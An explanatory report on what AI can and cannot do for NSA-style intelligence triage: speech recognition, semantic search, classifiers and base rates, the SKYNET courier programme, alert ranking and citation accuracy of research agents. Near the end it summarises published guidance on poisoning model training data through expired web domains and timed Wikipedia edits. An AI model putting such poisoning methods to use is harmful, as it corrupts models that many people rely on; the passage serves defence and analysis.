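Speech recognition systems now make very few mistakes on clear speech in major languages. The gains reported for a Chinese system in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply error rates of about 2% for Chinese and 4% for English on sentences read aloud. Noise makes errors much more common, especially in smaller languages. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports word error rates in noisy surroundings of 14.2% for English and 25.9% for Greek.

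Ordinary phone calls are even harder to transcribe. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognition software on real calls to an Indian customer service line in *Responsible ASR*. The models they tested date from about early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| System | Word error rate, Indian English | Word error rate, Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper, unmodified | 28.7% | 49.2% |
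| Google's telephone service | 27.2% | 36.9% |
| Nvidia's models, unmodified | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Nvidia's models after training on 50 hours of similar calls | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| The team's own best models | 12.3% | 16.6% |

Training on fifty hours of transcribed calls roughly halved the Nvidia models' errors. At the 2009 British price, transcribing that much would cost £75,000, a small sum for an intelligence agency. The team also trained its own models on 100,000 hours of untranscribed calls, and the NSA has presumably collected plenty of those. An internal guide that The Intercept published in 2015 indicated that the agency regularly updated its speech models with real intercepts. Results for unmodified commercial software may therefore understate what the NSA can do in languages where it has invested in transcription.

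For rare languages, the widest test is by Keren and colleagues. Their system got at most 10% of characters wrong in 78% of 1,570 languages. For languages with under ten hours of training speech, the average character error rate was 18%. But a single wrong letter can spoil a word. If each letter had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only 59% of five-letter words would be correct. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

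Accuracy also depends on the type of recording. Many of the languages appear mainly in one large collection of mostly religious material. When the team compared training methods using a smaller model, character error was roughly 4% to 7% on that collection, but 25% to 28% on data from Babel, an earlier IARPA programme for searching noisy conversations. Intercepted speech is likely to be more like the Babel data.

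Translation quality also drops as coverage widens. Keren and colleagues scored their system's direct translations of speech into English with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The system averaged 37.1 across the 21 languages of one test and 20.8 across the 101 of another. BLEU has the same weakness as word error rate, since a translation can lose the one name that matters and still score well.

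Slang is harder to assess because common tests contain little casual speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that accented, emotional and conversational speech worsens recognition but rarely appears in existing benchmarks. In Billa's older results, his baseline system had a word error rate of 12.5% on calls between strangers given a topic, but 24.8% on calls between relatives or close friends. Surveillance targets often talk to people they know well. Software can learn slang from examples, though. After training on Northern Irish calls, Byblos recognised "craic", an Irish word for fun or news, 16 of the 17 times it came up.

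Code words remain a problem even with better speech recognition. If the sales manager calls the guidance units "carpets", even a perfect transcript will contain only "carpets", and a search for missile parts won't find the call. Analysts have to work out the code from other evidence, such as a carpet order from a company that has never sold carpets. With speaker recognition, they can at least tell which calls are the sales manager's.

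### Searching by meaning

A keyword search also fails when a speaker chooses a different word. If the manager asks for "gyroscope sets", a search for "guidance units" will miss the request. One remedy is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search program converts the query into a list too and returns the texts whose lists are closest to it.

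Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a model gives "guidance units" the list (0.9, 0.1), "gyroscope sets" (0.8, 0.2) and "wedding guests" (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, treats each list as an arrow and compares their directions. It is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Guidance units" scores 0.99 against "gyroscope sets" and 0.22 against "wedding guests", so a search for "guidance units" would return "gyroscope sets" first.

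The same method works across languages. Agarwal and colleagues trained part of their MATERIAL system on foreign sentences paired with English translations. They treated every English word in a translation as relevant to the foreign sentence, and all other words in a fixed vocabulary as irrelevant. An English query could then match a Kazakh sentence without anyone translating either. Keren and colleagues used another model, SONAR, which embeds both speech and text, so a written query can in principle match a recording that has no transcript.

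However, texts with similar meanings may not be what the analyst wants. A search for guidance units might return messages about satellite navigation for tractors. "We shipped the forty units" and "we never shipped the forty units" may get very similar lists, although they mean opposite things. The lists may also blur names and numbers, so an order for four units from another company ranks close to the order for forty. If the manager says "carpets", his message will probably end up near other messages about carpets.

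A search for the closest texts also returns something even when the collection holds nothing relevant, because some text is always the closest. Engineers can set a similarity cut-off, but a strict one loses good matches and a loose one lets in bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues had their system estimate how many documents to return for each query. They also combined embeddings with several translation programs and tables of word translations, because each method found things the others missed. An analyst could likewise use exact search for Karimi's name and embeddings for any talk of missile parts.

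## Ranking items and spotting anomalies when targets are rare

Searches by word or meaning depend on an analyst knowing what to ask for. Triage also has to cover messages nobody has asked about, so software scores every item and puts the highest-scoring first. The two main scoring methods are a *classifier*, which learns from past examples what interesting items look like, and an *anomaly detector*, which learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. The NSA has not said which it uses for triage now, but leaked slides show it tested a classifier on phone records in 2012.

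### Two ways to score an item

To train a classifier for the missile-parts case, engineers would need emails that analysts had already marked as useful or useless. A program turns each email into features, which are measurable properties such as the number of recipients, the hour of sending and whether the text mentions a port. Training finds combinations of features that separate the useful emails from the rest. The classifier might then give a new email a score of 0.83 out of 1. If the agency has set the threshold at 0.8, the email goes to an analyst. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.83 may not mean that 83% of such emails are useful.

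As GovCIO Media warned, such a system is unreliable on items unlike its training examples. If it was trained on messages from traders who wrote openly about guidance units, it will probably give the sales manager's order for "carpets" a low score. Its examples also reflect analysts' past choices, because a kind of message that nobody opened can't have been marked useful. Rarity makes training harder too. When one item in 100,000 matters, a program that labels everything useless is right 99.999% of the time, so engineers can't judge a classifier by its overall accuracy.

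An anomaly detector needs only a history of each person, account or machine, not examples of wrongdoing. Suppose a computer at the shipyard normally sends out 50 megabytes a night, give or take 10, and one night sends 100. A simple detector divides the extra 50 by the usual variation of 10 to get a score of 5, and raises an alert if the threshold is 4. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested more elaborate versions. One also flagged pairings absent from the history, which could include an employee using an unfamiliar device. Another flagged events that rarely followed the two before them.

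Most unusual behaviour is innocent, and the shipyard may just have sent a customer a large set of drawings. But an intruder who takes five megabytes a night stays well under the threshold. Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker can also gradually teach such a system to treat his activity as normal. Fixed rules that match known attacks raise fewer false alarms, but *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that they fail entirely against new variants.

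### Why most alarms are false

Four measures help describe how well these tools work. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are of interest. *Recall* is the share of interesting items that the software flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of uninteresting items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are interesting, so it determines how much of an analyst's reading is wasted.

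Bayes' theorem connects them. It gives the probability that an item is of interest once the software has flagged it:

P(interest | flag) = P(flag | interest) × P(interest) / P(flag)

The left side is precision. On the right, P(flag | interest) is recall, *r*, and P(interest) is the base rate, *b*. The software flags some items correctly, and these make up *b* × *r* of the total. It flags others by mistake, and with a false positive rate of *f* these make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Together they give P(flag), so:

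precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the agency has 10 million items, 100 of them relevant, and the software flags 90 of those. The base rate is 0.00001 and recall is 90%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Items read per useful item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,112 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 12 |
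| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% | 2 |

If only 100 of 10 million items are interesting, a false positive rate of 0.1% leaves analysts with more than a hundred items to read for each one that matters. Better recall hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the other 9,999,900 items. Finding all 100 interesting items at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

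People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The same software can do very well on a smaller set of items. Suppose an analyst's query has cut the 10 million items to 3,000, and 30 of those matter. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the software would flag 27 useful items and about three useless ones, for a precision of 90%. In practice the false positive rate would probably rise, since messages that match the same query resemble each other more than random ones do. Even so, precision depends heavily on whether Imbordino's "triage" means ranking everything the agency collects or only what its analysts' queries return.

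### What a reading budget does to recall

Suppose a team has time to review 200 of the 10 million items each day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the software flags about 10,090 items. If the team picked 200 of those at random, it would find about two of the 100 that matter.

Reading from the top of a ranked list works better, and has the same effect as raising the threshold until only 200 items pass. Suppose 100 items matter, and the top 10,090 include 90 of them, the top 200 include 50 and the top 100 include 35. An engineer could truthfully report 90% recall, but this team would get 50% because it reads only 200 items. If the volume then doubled with the same mix of items, 200 would matter each day and the top 200 would include 70 of them, so recall would fall to 35% with the same software.

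Canale measured this effect in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Simple pattern rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms, they found 1%. A better method combined weak signals about the same person or machine and gave less weight to rules that fired often. It found 49% of attacks with a limit of ten false alarms a day. When the simulated fleet was ten times larger, the share of attacks it found within that limit halved.

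Collecting more data can therefore lower the share of important items that analysts see, unless the agency improves the ranking or adds analysts. Reading time also limits this share, called recall, however good the ranking is. If 100 items matter and analysts can read only 50, even a perfect ranking gives 50% recall.

### SKYNET and the couriers

The best-documented case of the NSA ranking people this way is SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. *SKYNET* (2012), a leaked NSA presentation from June of that year, describes an experiment that started from "a handful of courier selectors" and looked for phones with similar patterns of use. The experiment covered about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts used only metadata and did not follow chains of calls from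 known suspects.

They measured 80 features of each phone's calls and movements. Couriers travelled more than most people, for example, so their phones connected to more cell sites. According to The Intercept, a second presentation listed other signs, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and phones that only received calls.

The analysts had only seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity from known couriers. For each test, they held one pair out, trained on the other six and checked how highly the held-out pair scored. Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the best version of this method flagged 20% of ordinary Pakistani phones. Earlier tests had gone better. According to the slides, performance was much worse against people who had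 stayed in the region, who are harder to tell apart from couriers than random phone users elsewhere are.

A classifier called a random forest did far better. It builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their votes. It cut the false positive rate to 0.18% while still missing half the couriers. The analysts then added mobile numbers from NSA reports containing the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%.

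A false alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. The lower rate would produce about 4,400. Nobody has published the number of real couriers. If there were 100, the better classifier would flag 50 of them along with about 4,400 other people, for a precision of about 1%.

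The rates rest on very little data. The analysts tested against 100,000 random phones, so 0.008% is eight phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four. A few phones either way would change the result a lot. The slides also give a mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the list, of about 1/10 for the first random forest. At that model's false positive rate of 0.18%, half the couriers ranked below roughly 180 ordinary phones. One or two couriers near the top must therefore account for most of the average, so it doesn't mean that a typical courier ranked about tenth. With the extra training data, the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, falling to 1/14, even though the false positive rate improved by a factor of more than 20.

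When the analysts ran the better classifier on all 55 million phones, 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500. The NSA took this as a sign that it was "on the right track", and it does show that the ranking was much better than chance. But existing targets were not necessarily couriers. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's spy agency on the visible part of the list, and one person identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones could have been discoveries or false alarms.

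According to one slide, the highest-scoring person who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, though the slide does not say that he ranked first overall. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera, but the presentation contains no evidence that he belonged to either group. Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. The slide also gives him a terrorist watch-list number, which suggests that the government had suspected him before SKYNET ranked him.

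A reporter who travels to meet militants and takes their calls may well use a phone the way a courier does. The classifier may have been right about his behaviour, but phone records alone could not show the reason for it.

When the slides drew wider attention in 2016, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method, but that the NSA had too little training data, the data were unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes a harsher criticism, that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested on the records it trained on.

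The slides show that the analysts held out each courier pair, which partly answers that objection. They don't show whether the analysts also separated the ordinary phones used for training from those used for testing. Suspects also swapped SIM cards, so two of the seven pairs might have belonged to one person. In that case, holding out one pair would have left a near copy of it in the training data.

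Other commentators replied that a score was probably only a lead. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that he expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts made the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* likewise described it as unlikely that targets for drone strikes were chosen using SKYNET alone, and more likely that it was one of several sources. The slides partly support this reading, since they describe the results as preliminary and never mention strikes. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions, and outsiders don't know whether the programme went any further.

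If a score was only a lead, a team could check a list of 500 names, and an analyst might spend an afternoon on a name that was wrongly listed. The harm to the person named depends on what the agency does next and on how far analysts resist the common tendency to trust a machine's score.

### Sorting security alerts

Network defenders have debated the same problem for decades. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only two real ones. Studies of industrial plants suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly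 detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high, though a few other systems came close to the required rate.

Networks have since grown, and *BARS* (2026) calculates that a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100,000 false alerts a day on a network with 10 million harmless daily connections. Papers in this field also use "false positive rate" for a different measure, the share of alerts that are false. *CORTEX* (2025) uses it this way when it cites rates approaching 99%, meaning that only about one alert in a hundred is real, but it also cites industry reports that put the share at 40–45%.

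Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as a false positive. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed security staff, who attributed most false positives to benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detects suspicious activity that has a legitimate cause. An administrator who copies a database at midnight may set off the same alarm as a thief, and only someone who knows the company can tell the difference. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, note that outside security providers struggle because they see little of their clients' business. The NSA would have the same difficulty with the shipyard's logs.

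Simple scoring can still help a lot. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked alerts in eight data sets without machine learning. An alert scored higher if its rule was severe or rarely fired, if many alerts or many kinds of alert hit the same machine within a short time, or if it did not recur on a regular schedule. On average, a random attack alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a random false one, compared with 72% for sorting by severity alone and 50% for no sorting.

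That means an average of 8% of false alerts rank above each real one. In one company's data, six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week, so at that rate about 1,200 false alerts would rank above a real one. Analysts may do better in practice, because an attack often sets off several alerts and they need to reach only one of them.

Simple methods sometimes rank alerts better than more advanced software. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups, with time to read a quarter of the groups. An AI model put only 6.0% of the attack groups into that quarter, which is worse than choosing at random. Ranking the groups by how many alerts they contained caught 42.4%. The model was given little beyond the type of alert and a rough count. Counting probably did well because many attacks trigger a lot of alerts, and it would be a poor way to find the patient intruders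 McCormack described.

Language models can use much more information than a count. In a small test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alerts and caught four of the five real ones. With so few alerts, its true recall could be from about 28% to 99%, and its false positive rate could be as high as almost 12%.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, ran a larger test with 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They set up GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in five common ways and let it search the surrounding logs. Every set-up missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The model often dismissed an alert because a search found nothing, even though it might have searched in the wrong place. One set-up dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search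 returned records.

The team then redesigned the process around the same model. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, so its precision was 95%. But 18% of the alerts in the test were attacks. With the same error rates on 20,000 alerts a day, of which 20 were attacks, it would escalate 19 attack alerts and about 235 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 8%. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from noisy scans of a web server, and only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges.

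A language model used as a filter did less well in Canale's simulation, where it removed 90% of the false alarms but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks that reached it. A filter with those rates would cut the 10,090 flagged items in the worked example to about 1,050, but would keep only 50 to 62 of the 90 important ones. In the simulation, a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts reduced these losses. The complete system, with Google's Gemini 4 as the final stage, found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found 17% of attacks of types that were not used to tune it.

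Much better figures exist for narrow, familiar tasks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2021 system with 99.6% recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%, which matches the best rate in the worked example. That result covers only one organisation's most critical class of alerts, and the features the system used are not public. According to the survey, companies typically accept a filter only if it misses under 2% of attacks, and to apply that limit they have to know how many attacks it misses.

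### Estimating what the software missed

An agency can measure precision by recording whether analysts judge the items they read to be important. To measure recall, it also needs to know how many important items it discarded. Some of these are found later, for example when a company discovers a break-in, but a successful spy may never be discovered.

Lawyers have a similar problem in large lawsuits, where they use software to rank documents and stop reading when few relevant ones seem to remain. To check, they can read a random sample of the unread documents and calculate its *elusion*, the proportion that is relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

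Sampling works well when misses are fairly common. In the earlier queue example, software discarded 3,000 items a day, and one in a hundred mattered. After 30 days it would have discarded 90,000 items, 900 of them important. A random sample of 2,399 would include about 24 important ones, and the agency could estimate that it had missed between 540 and 1,260 important items in total.

Sampling the discarded items works badly when targets are very rare. In the example of 10 million items, the software missed ten important ones, and a sample of 2,399 would have about a 0.24% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would almost certainly find nothing, and could then be 95% confident only that the pile held fewer than about 12,500 important items. Since the software had found 90, its recall could be 90% or under 1%. To show that recall was at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 330,000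 random discards without finding anything important. A team reading 200 a day would need four and a half years, and nearly all of the messages would come from people of no intelligence interest.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that sellers of legal review software have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall. Even a two-point margin of error amounts to 200,000 items in a collection of 10 million.

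Reviewers can improve the odds by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed items are most likely to be. This would not find the order for "carpets" if the classifier had ranked it near the bottom. Reviewers can also compare several independent searches. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught. The basic formula squares the number of items found exactly once and divides the result by twice the number found exactly twice. If 20 important items turned up in only one search and ten in exactly two, the estimate is 400 / 20, or 20 items still unfound. The estimate is too low when every search has the same blind spot, which can easily happen. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five set-ups missed the same 26 attack alerts.

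Testers can also plant items, such as a simulated break-in or an invented order for missile parts, and count how many the software flags. This directly measures recall, but only for the tricks they thought of.

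## Language models and agents that search and summarise across sources

A ranking program scores each item separately. It might put an intercepted message near the top of an analyst's list, but it wouldn't show that the message explains a strange entry in a shipyard's network logs. In Defense One's paraphrase, Imbordino spoke of analysts using AI to evaluate disparate pieces of information, and he seems to have meant making connections like this one.

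The NSA has not publicly described any tool of its own that searches and summarises across sources. The closest public evidence comes from "deep research" products, which search the web and write reports with citations. Since May 2025, the agency has also issued three sets of guidance to other organisations on what it thinks can go wrong with AI systems and the data they use.

### From a question to an answer with citations

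A language model by itself can draw only on its training text and whatever text a user gives it. A commercial model's training text won't include last week's intercepts, and the model can't take in a whole database at once. The usual solution is *retrieval*, in which a search program uses keywords or embeddings to pick perhaps twenty records that look relevant to the question. Other software numbers these records and passes them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from the records and cite them. If the model writes that a company ordered forty units and cites record 3, the analyst can open record 3 and check.

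A language model can't use a record that the search missed, and it may add information from its training text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA co-wrote, warns that models with access to documents and tools may still rely on internal knowledge, often without making that clear.

One round of retrieval works well when the answer to a question sits in a few similar records. In an investigation, the analyst often doesn't know what to search for next until the first results come back, so an agent searches repeatedly. *Follow the Entities* (2026) describes the basic loop. The agent receives a question and a collection of documents, searches the collection, reads whatever looks promising and updates its set of supporting documents as it finds evidence. It then returns an answer along with that set. A plain collection has no links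 between related documents, so the agent has to search again after each useful find. To address this, the paper proposes a map, prepared in advance, that links documents through the people, places and things they mention.

A language model can only write text, so to search, it writes a request in a fixed format, which a program carries out before adding the results to the model's input. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) illustrates it with a travel assistant that looks up visa rules and flights through separate tools. An intelligence agency's tools might query a database of intercepts, look up who holds an internet address or disassemble a malware sample.

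### A shipyard, a message and a malware sample

Suppose the shipyard notices that one of its computers has been connecting at night to an unfamiliar internet address, 203.0.113.45, and gives the NSA its logs. The agency already holds an intercepted message about a new server, and a malware sample that an engineering firm found on a laptop in April. Nobody has linked these three pieces of evidence. An analyst asks an AI agent to find out who controls the address and whether the shipyard has lost any data.

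| Step | What the agent does or finds | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | It decides to ask who has held the address, which messages mention it and which malware contacts it | It never asks whether several customers share the server |
| Read the logs | The computer connected nine times between 20 February and 30 March | It mistakes the shipyard's local time for universal time |
| Look up the address | A new customer rented it on 11 March, and a bakery had it before | It blames the new customer for the February connections |
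| Search the intercepts | On 12 March someone wrote that "the new box ends in 45, use it for the yard" | The word for "yard" may also mean a lorry depot, and nearly 17 million addresses end in 45 |
| Search the malware store | The engineering firm's sample contains the full address | Several groups may use the same malware |
| Search for the writer's nickname | An allied agency's report links the nickname to a known hacking group | That report may rest on the same message |
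| Write the draft | "The group rented the server and used it to steal ship designs" | The logs show how much data left, but not what it was |

A more careful, less exciting draft would say that an unknown customer rented the address on 11 March and that a message the next day may refer to it. It would add that malware from another company was built to contact the same address, and that the shipyard's computer sent 600 megabytes of unknown content there after the rental began. It would also note that the February connections came before the rental, so the new customer does not account for them.

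The agent could produce either draft from the same records, with a citation after every sentence. An analyst who opened the logs and the rental record would find the mistake about February. But the citations would not show that the agent had failed to check for shared servers, so the analyst also needs to see the agent's plan and searches.

Joining records from different sources would still be valuable. Each record is weak evidence on its own, and an analyst working on shipyards might never have searched a malware store for something an engineering firm submitted. How much time an agent saves, after subtracting the time spent checking its draft, is a separate question.

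### How small errors build up

A real investigation could take many more steps than this one. If an agent takes 30 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. At 99% per step it rises to 74%, and at 99.9% to 97%. To get all 30 steps right in 95% of investigations, the agent could make no more than about one error in every 585 steps.

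This calculation only approximates how real agents behave. Some errors do no harm, such as opening an irrelevant file and ignoring it. An agent can also correct itself when a later search contradicts an earlier guess. If the 98% agent corrected half its errors, it would do as well as the 99% one.

Other errors carry over into later steps. If the agent misreads the time zone in the logs, every later comparison of dates will contain the same mistake. When errors cluster like this, more investigations are free of errors than the 55% figure implies, but the rest contain several mistakes that seem to confirm each other. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar danger in systems with several agents, where one agent invents something and the next accepts it as true.

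In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The team compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, so that they attributed each error only to the agent that introduced it. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as errors.

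Combining documents seems to be much harder for agents than summarising one. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's system, a searcher that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62.0% of them, and the researcher that wrote notes from those summaries did so in 70.8%. A weaker model can't fully explain this gap, because the lowest rate came from GPT-5 nano, one of the smallest models in the test.

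The exact rates are less certain because the judge was another language model, whose verdicts matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry a citation forward rather than falsehoods. In Nvidia's system, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final reports, and about 31% of its errors were statements that its material did not support.

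Two simple changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points. The first was instructing the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the second was giving it extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. In the shipyard case, the agent that writes the draft should likewise get the intercepted message, in the original and in translation, rather than another agent's summary.

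A second agent could also check the first, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, but this works poorly when both agents have the same blind spot. The set-ups that Tsegai and colleagues tested on security alerts shared a blind spot.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models cited their sources when answering research questions on the web. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. Someone who only skimmed a cited page might therefore wrongly conclude that the claim was sound.

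The models' citations became less accurate as they searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. The two-call figures probably rest on very few citations, since GPT-5.4's exact figure, 78.6%, matches 11 out of 14. But GPT-5.4's figure also fell from 46% to 17% between limits of 10 and 150 calls.

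The scoring was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage was applied to all the preceding sentences that had none, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Some failures may therefore reflect careless placement of citations. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the test did not cover private document collections, which would be closer to the NSA's databases.

Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one that found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Even at 94% accuracy, there is about a 29% chance that every citation would be correct in a draft with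 20 independent claims.

The same paper distinguishes these unsupported claims from invented sources. An intelligence agency could catch most invented sources automatically, because a program can check whether a record number exists in the database. Checking whether a cited record supports the draft's claim is harder, because a person or another model has to read the record.

None of these figures measures what the agents failed to find. The relevance scores show that models usually cite pages on the right subject, but an agent could cite 20 relevant records and miss the one message that would change the conclusion. It is hard to estimate how often that happens, for the same reason that it is hard to estimate a ranking program's recall.

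### Shared origins, contradictions and missing evidence

An answer can cite several sources accurately and still rest on one piece of evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed a check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same origin. Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting. In the shipyard case, the allied agency's report would add no new evidence if it was based on the same intercepted message. An agent may have more trouble noticing this in intelligence reports than on the web, because the reports often conceal their sources.

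Zhao and colleagues graded answers with a series of checks. A good answer cites a relevant document, then a second one, and the two must have independent origins. It must then notice any disagreement, say which source claims what, and weigh conflicting sources by their authority, date and consistency. The team trained a small model to apply these checks and used its grades to train a second model to write better answers. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. After training, about 60% of the answers still failed at or before the check for noticing disagreement. For some questions, though, every available document had the same origin, so no honest answer could have scored higher.

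Models are much better at finding contradictions when that is their only task. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare claims with sets of documents, one document at a time. It found 90% of the cases in which some documents supported a claim and others contradicted it, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real.

The team also had three smaller models write answers to 100 questions on which the documents disagreed. About half the claims in those answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models for balanced answers changed that share by no more than two percentage points, and the most strongly worded request made one model slightly worse.

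An agency could therefore compare each claim with each record in a separate step after the agent has written its draft. Checking 20 claims against 50 records takes 1,000 comparisons, which a computer can do far more easily than a person. This should catch a draft that blames the new customer for the February connections, if the rental record is among the 50.

Models also have to recognise when evidence is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that developers typically train language models to produce text like the material people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The models may then fill gaps with something plausible. *DocAtlas* (2026) tries to prevent this by requiring an agent that reads long documents to answer "Not answerable" if the pages it has read don't contain enough information. The agent must not guess or answer a related question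 instead.

A search can come back empty for several reasons. The malware database may hold no matching sample, or the agent may have typed the address incorrectly. The logs may have expired, or the analyst may not have permission to see the relevant file. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. A useful draft would list the databases the agent searched and the terms and dates it used, so that a reader can judge whether the empty result is informative.

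### False data and hidden instructions

The NSA collects much of its material from people who want to mislead it. A target who suspects surveillance can lie in an email, and human analysts have always had to allow for that. A program that reads thousands of messages may repeat a lie in many summaries before anyone questions it.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with American and allied partners, deals mainly with false material in the data that developers use to train models. Some training collections are lists of links to web pages, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses on a list and put new content there. An attacker could control enough of a collection to affect a model trained on it for roughly $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. Attackers could also edit Wikipedia just before it publishes one of its regular copies, and the guidance cites an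 estimate that they could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. An agency that uses a commercial model is exposed to any false material that the model's developer failed to filter out.

The recommended defences include digital signatures, a log of where each item came from, and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that no longer match if someone alters a file. These can prove that the intercepted message hasn't changed since the NSA stored it, but not that it was true when the hackers wrote it.

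For data from the web, the agencies also suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, because an attacker would then have to alter many of them. This check is less useful when one group controls all the sources. In the shipyard case, the same hackers could have written both the message and the malware. If they put another group's nickname in both, the match would help them blame that group.

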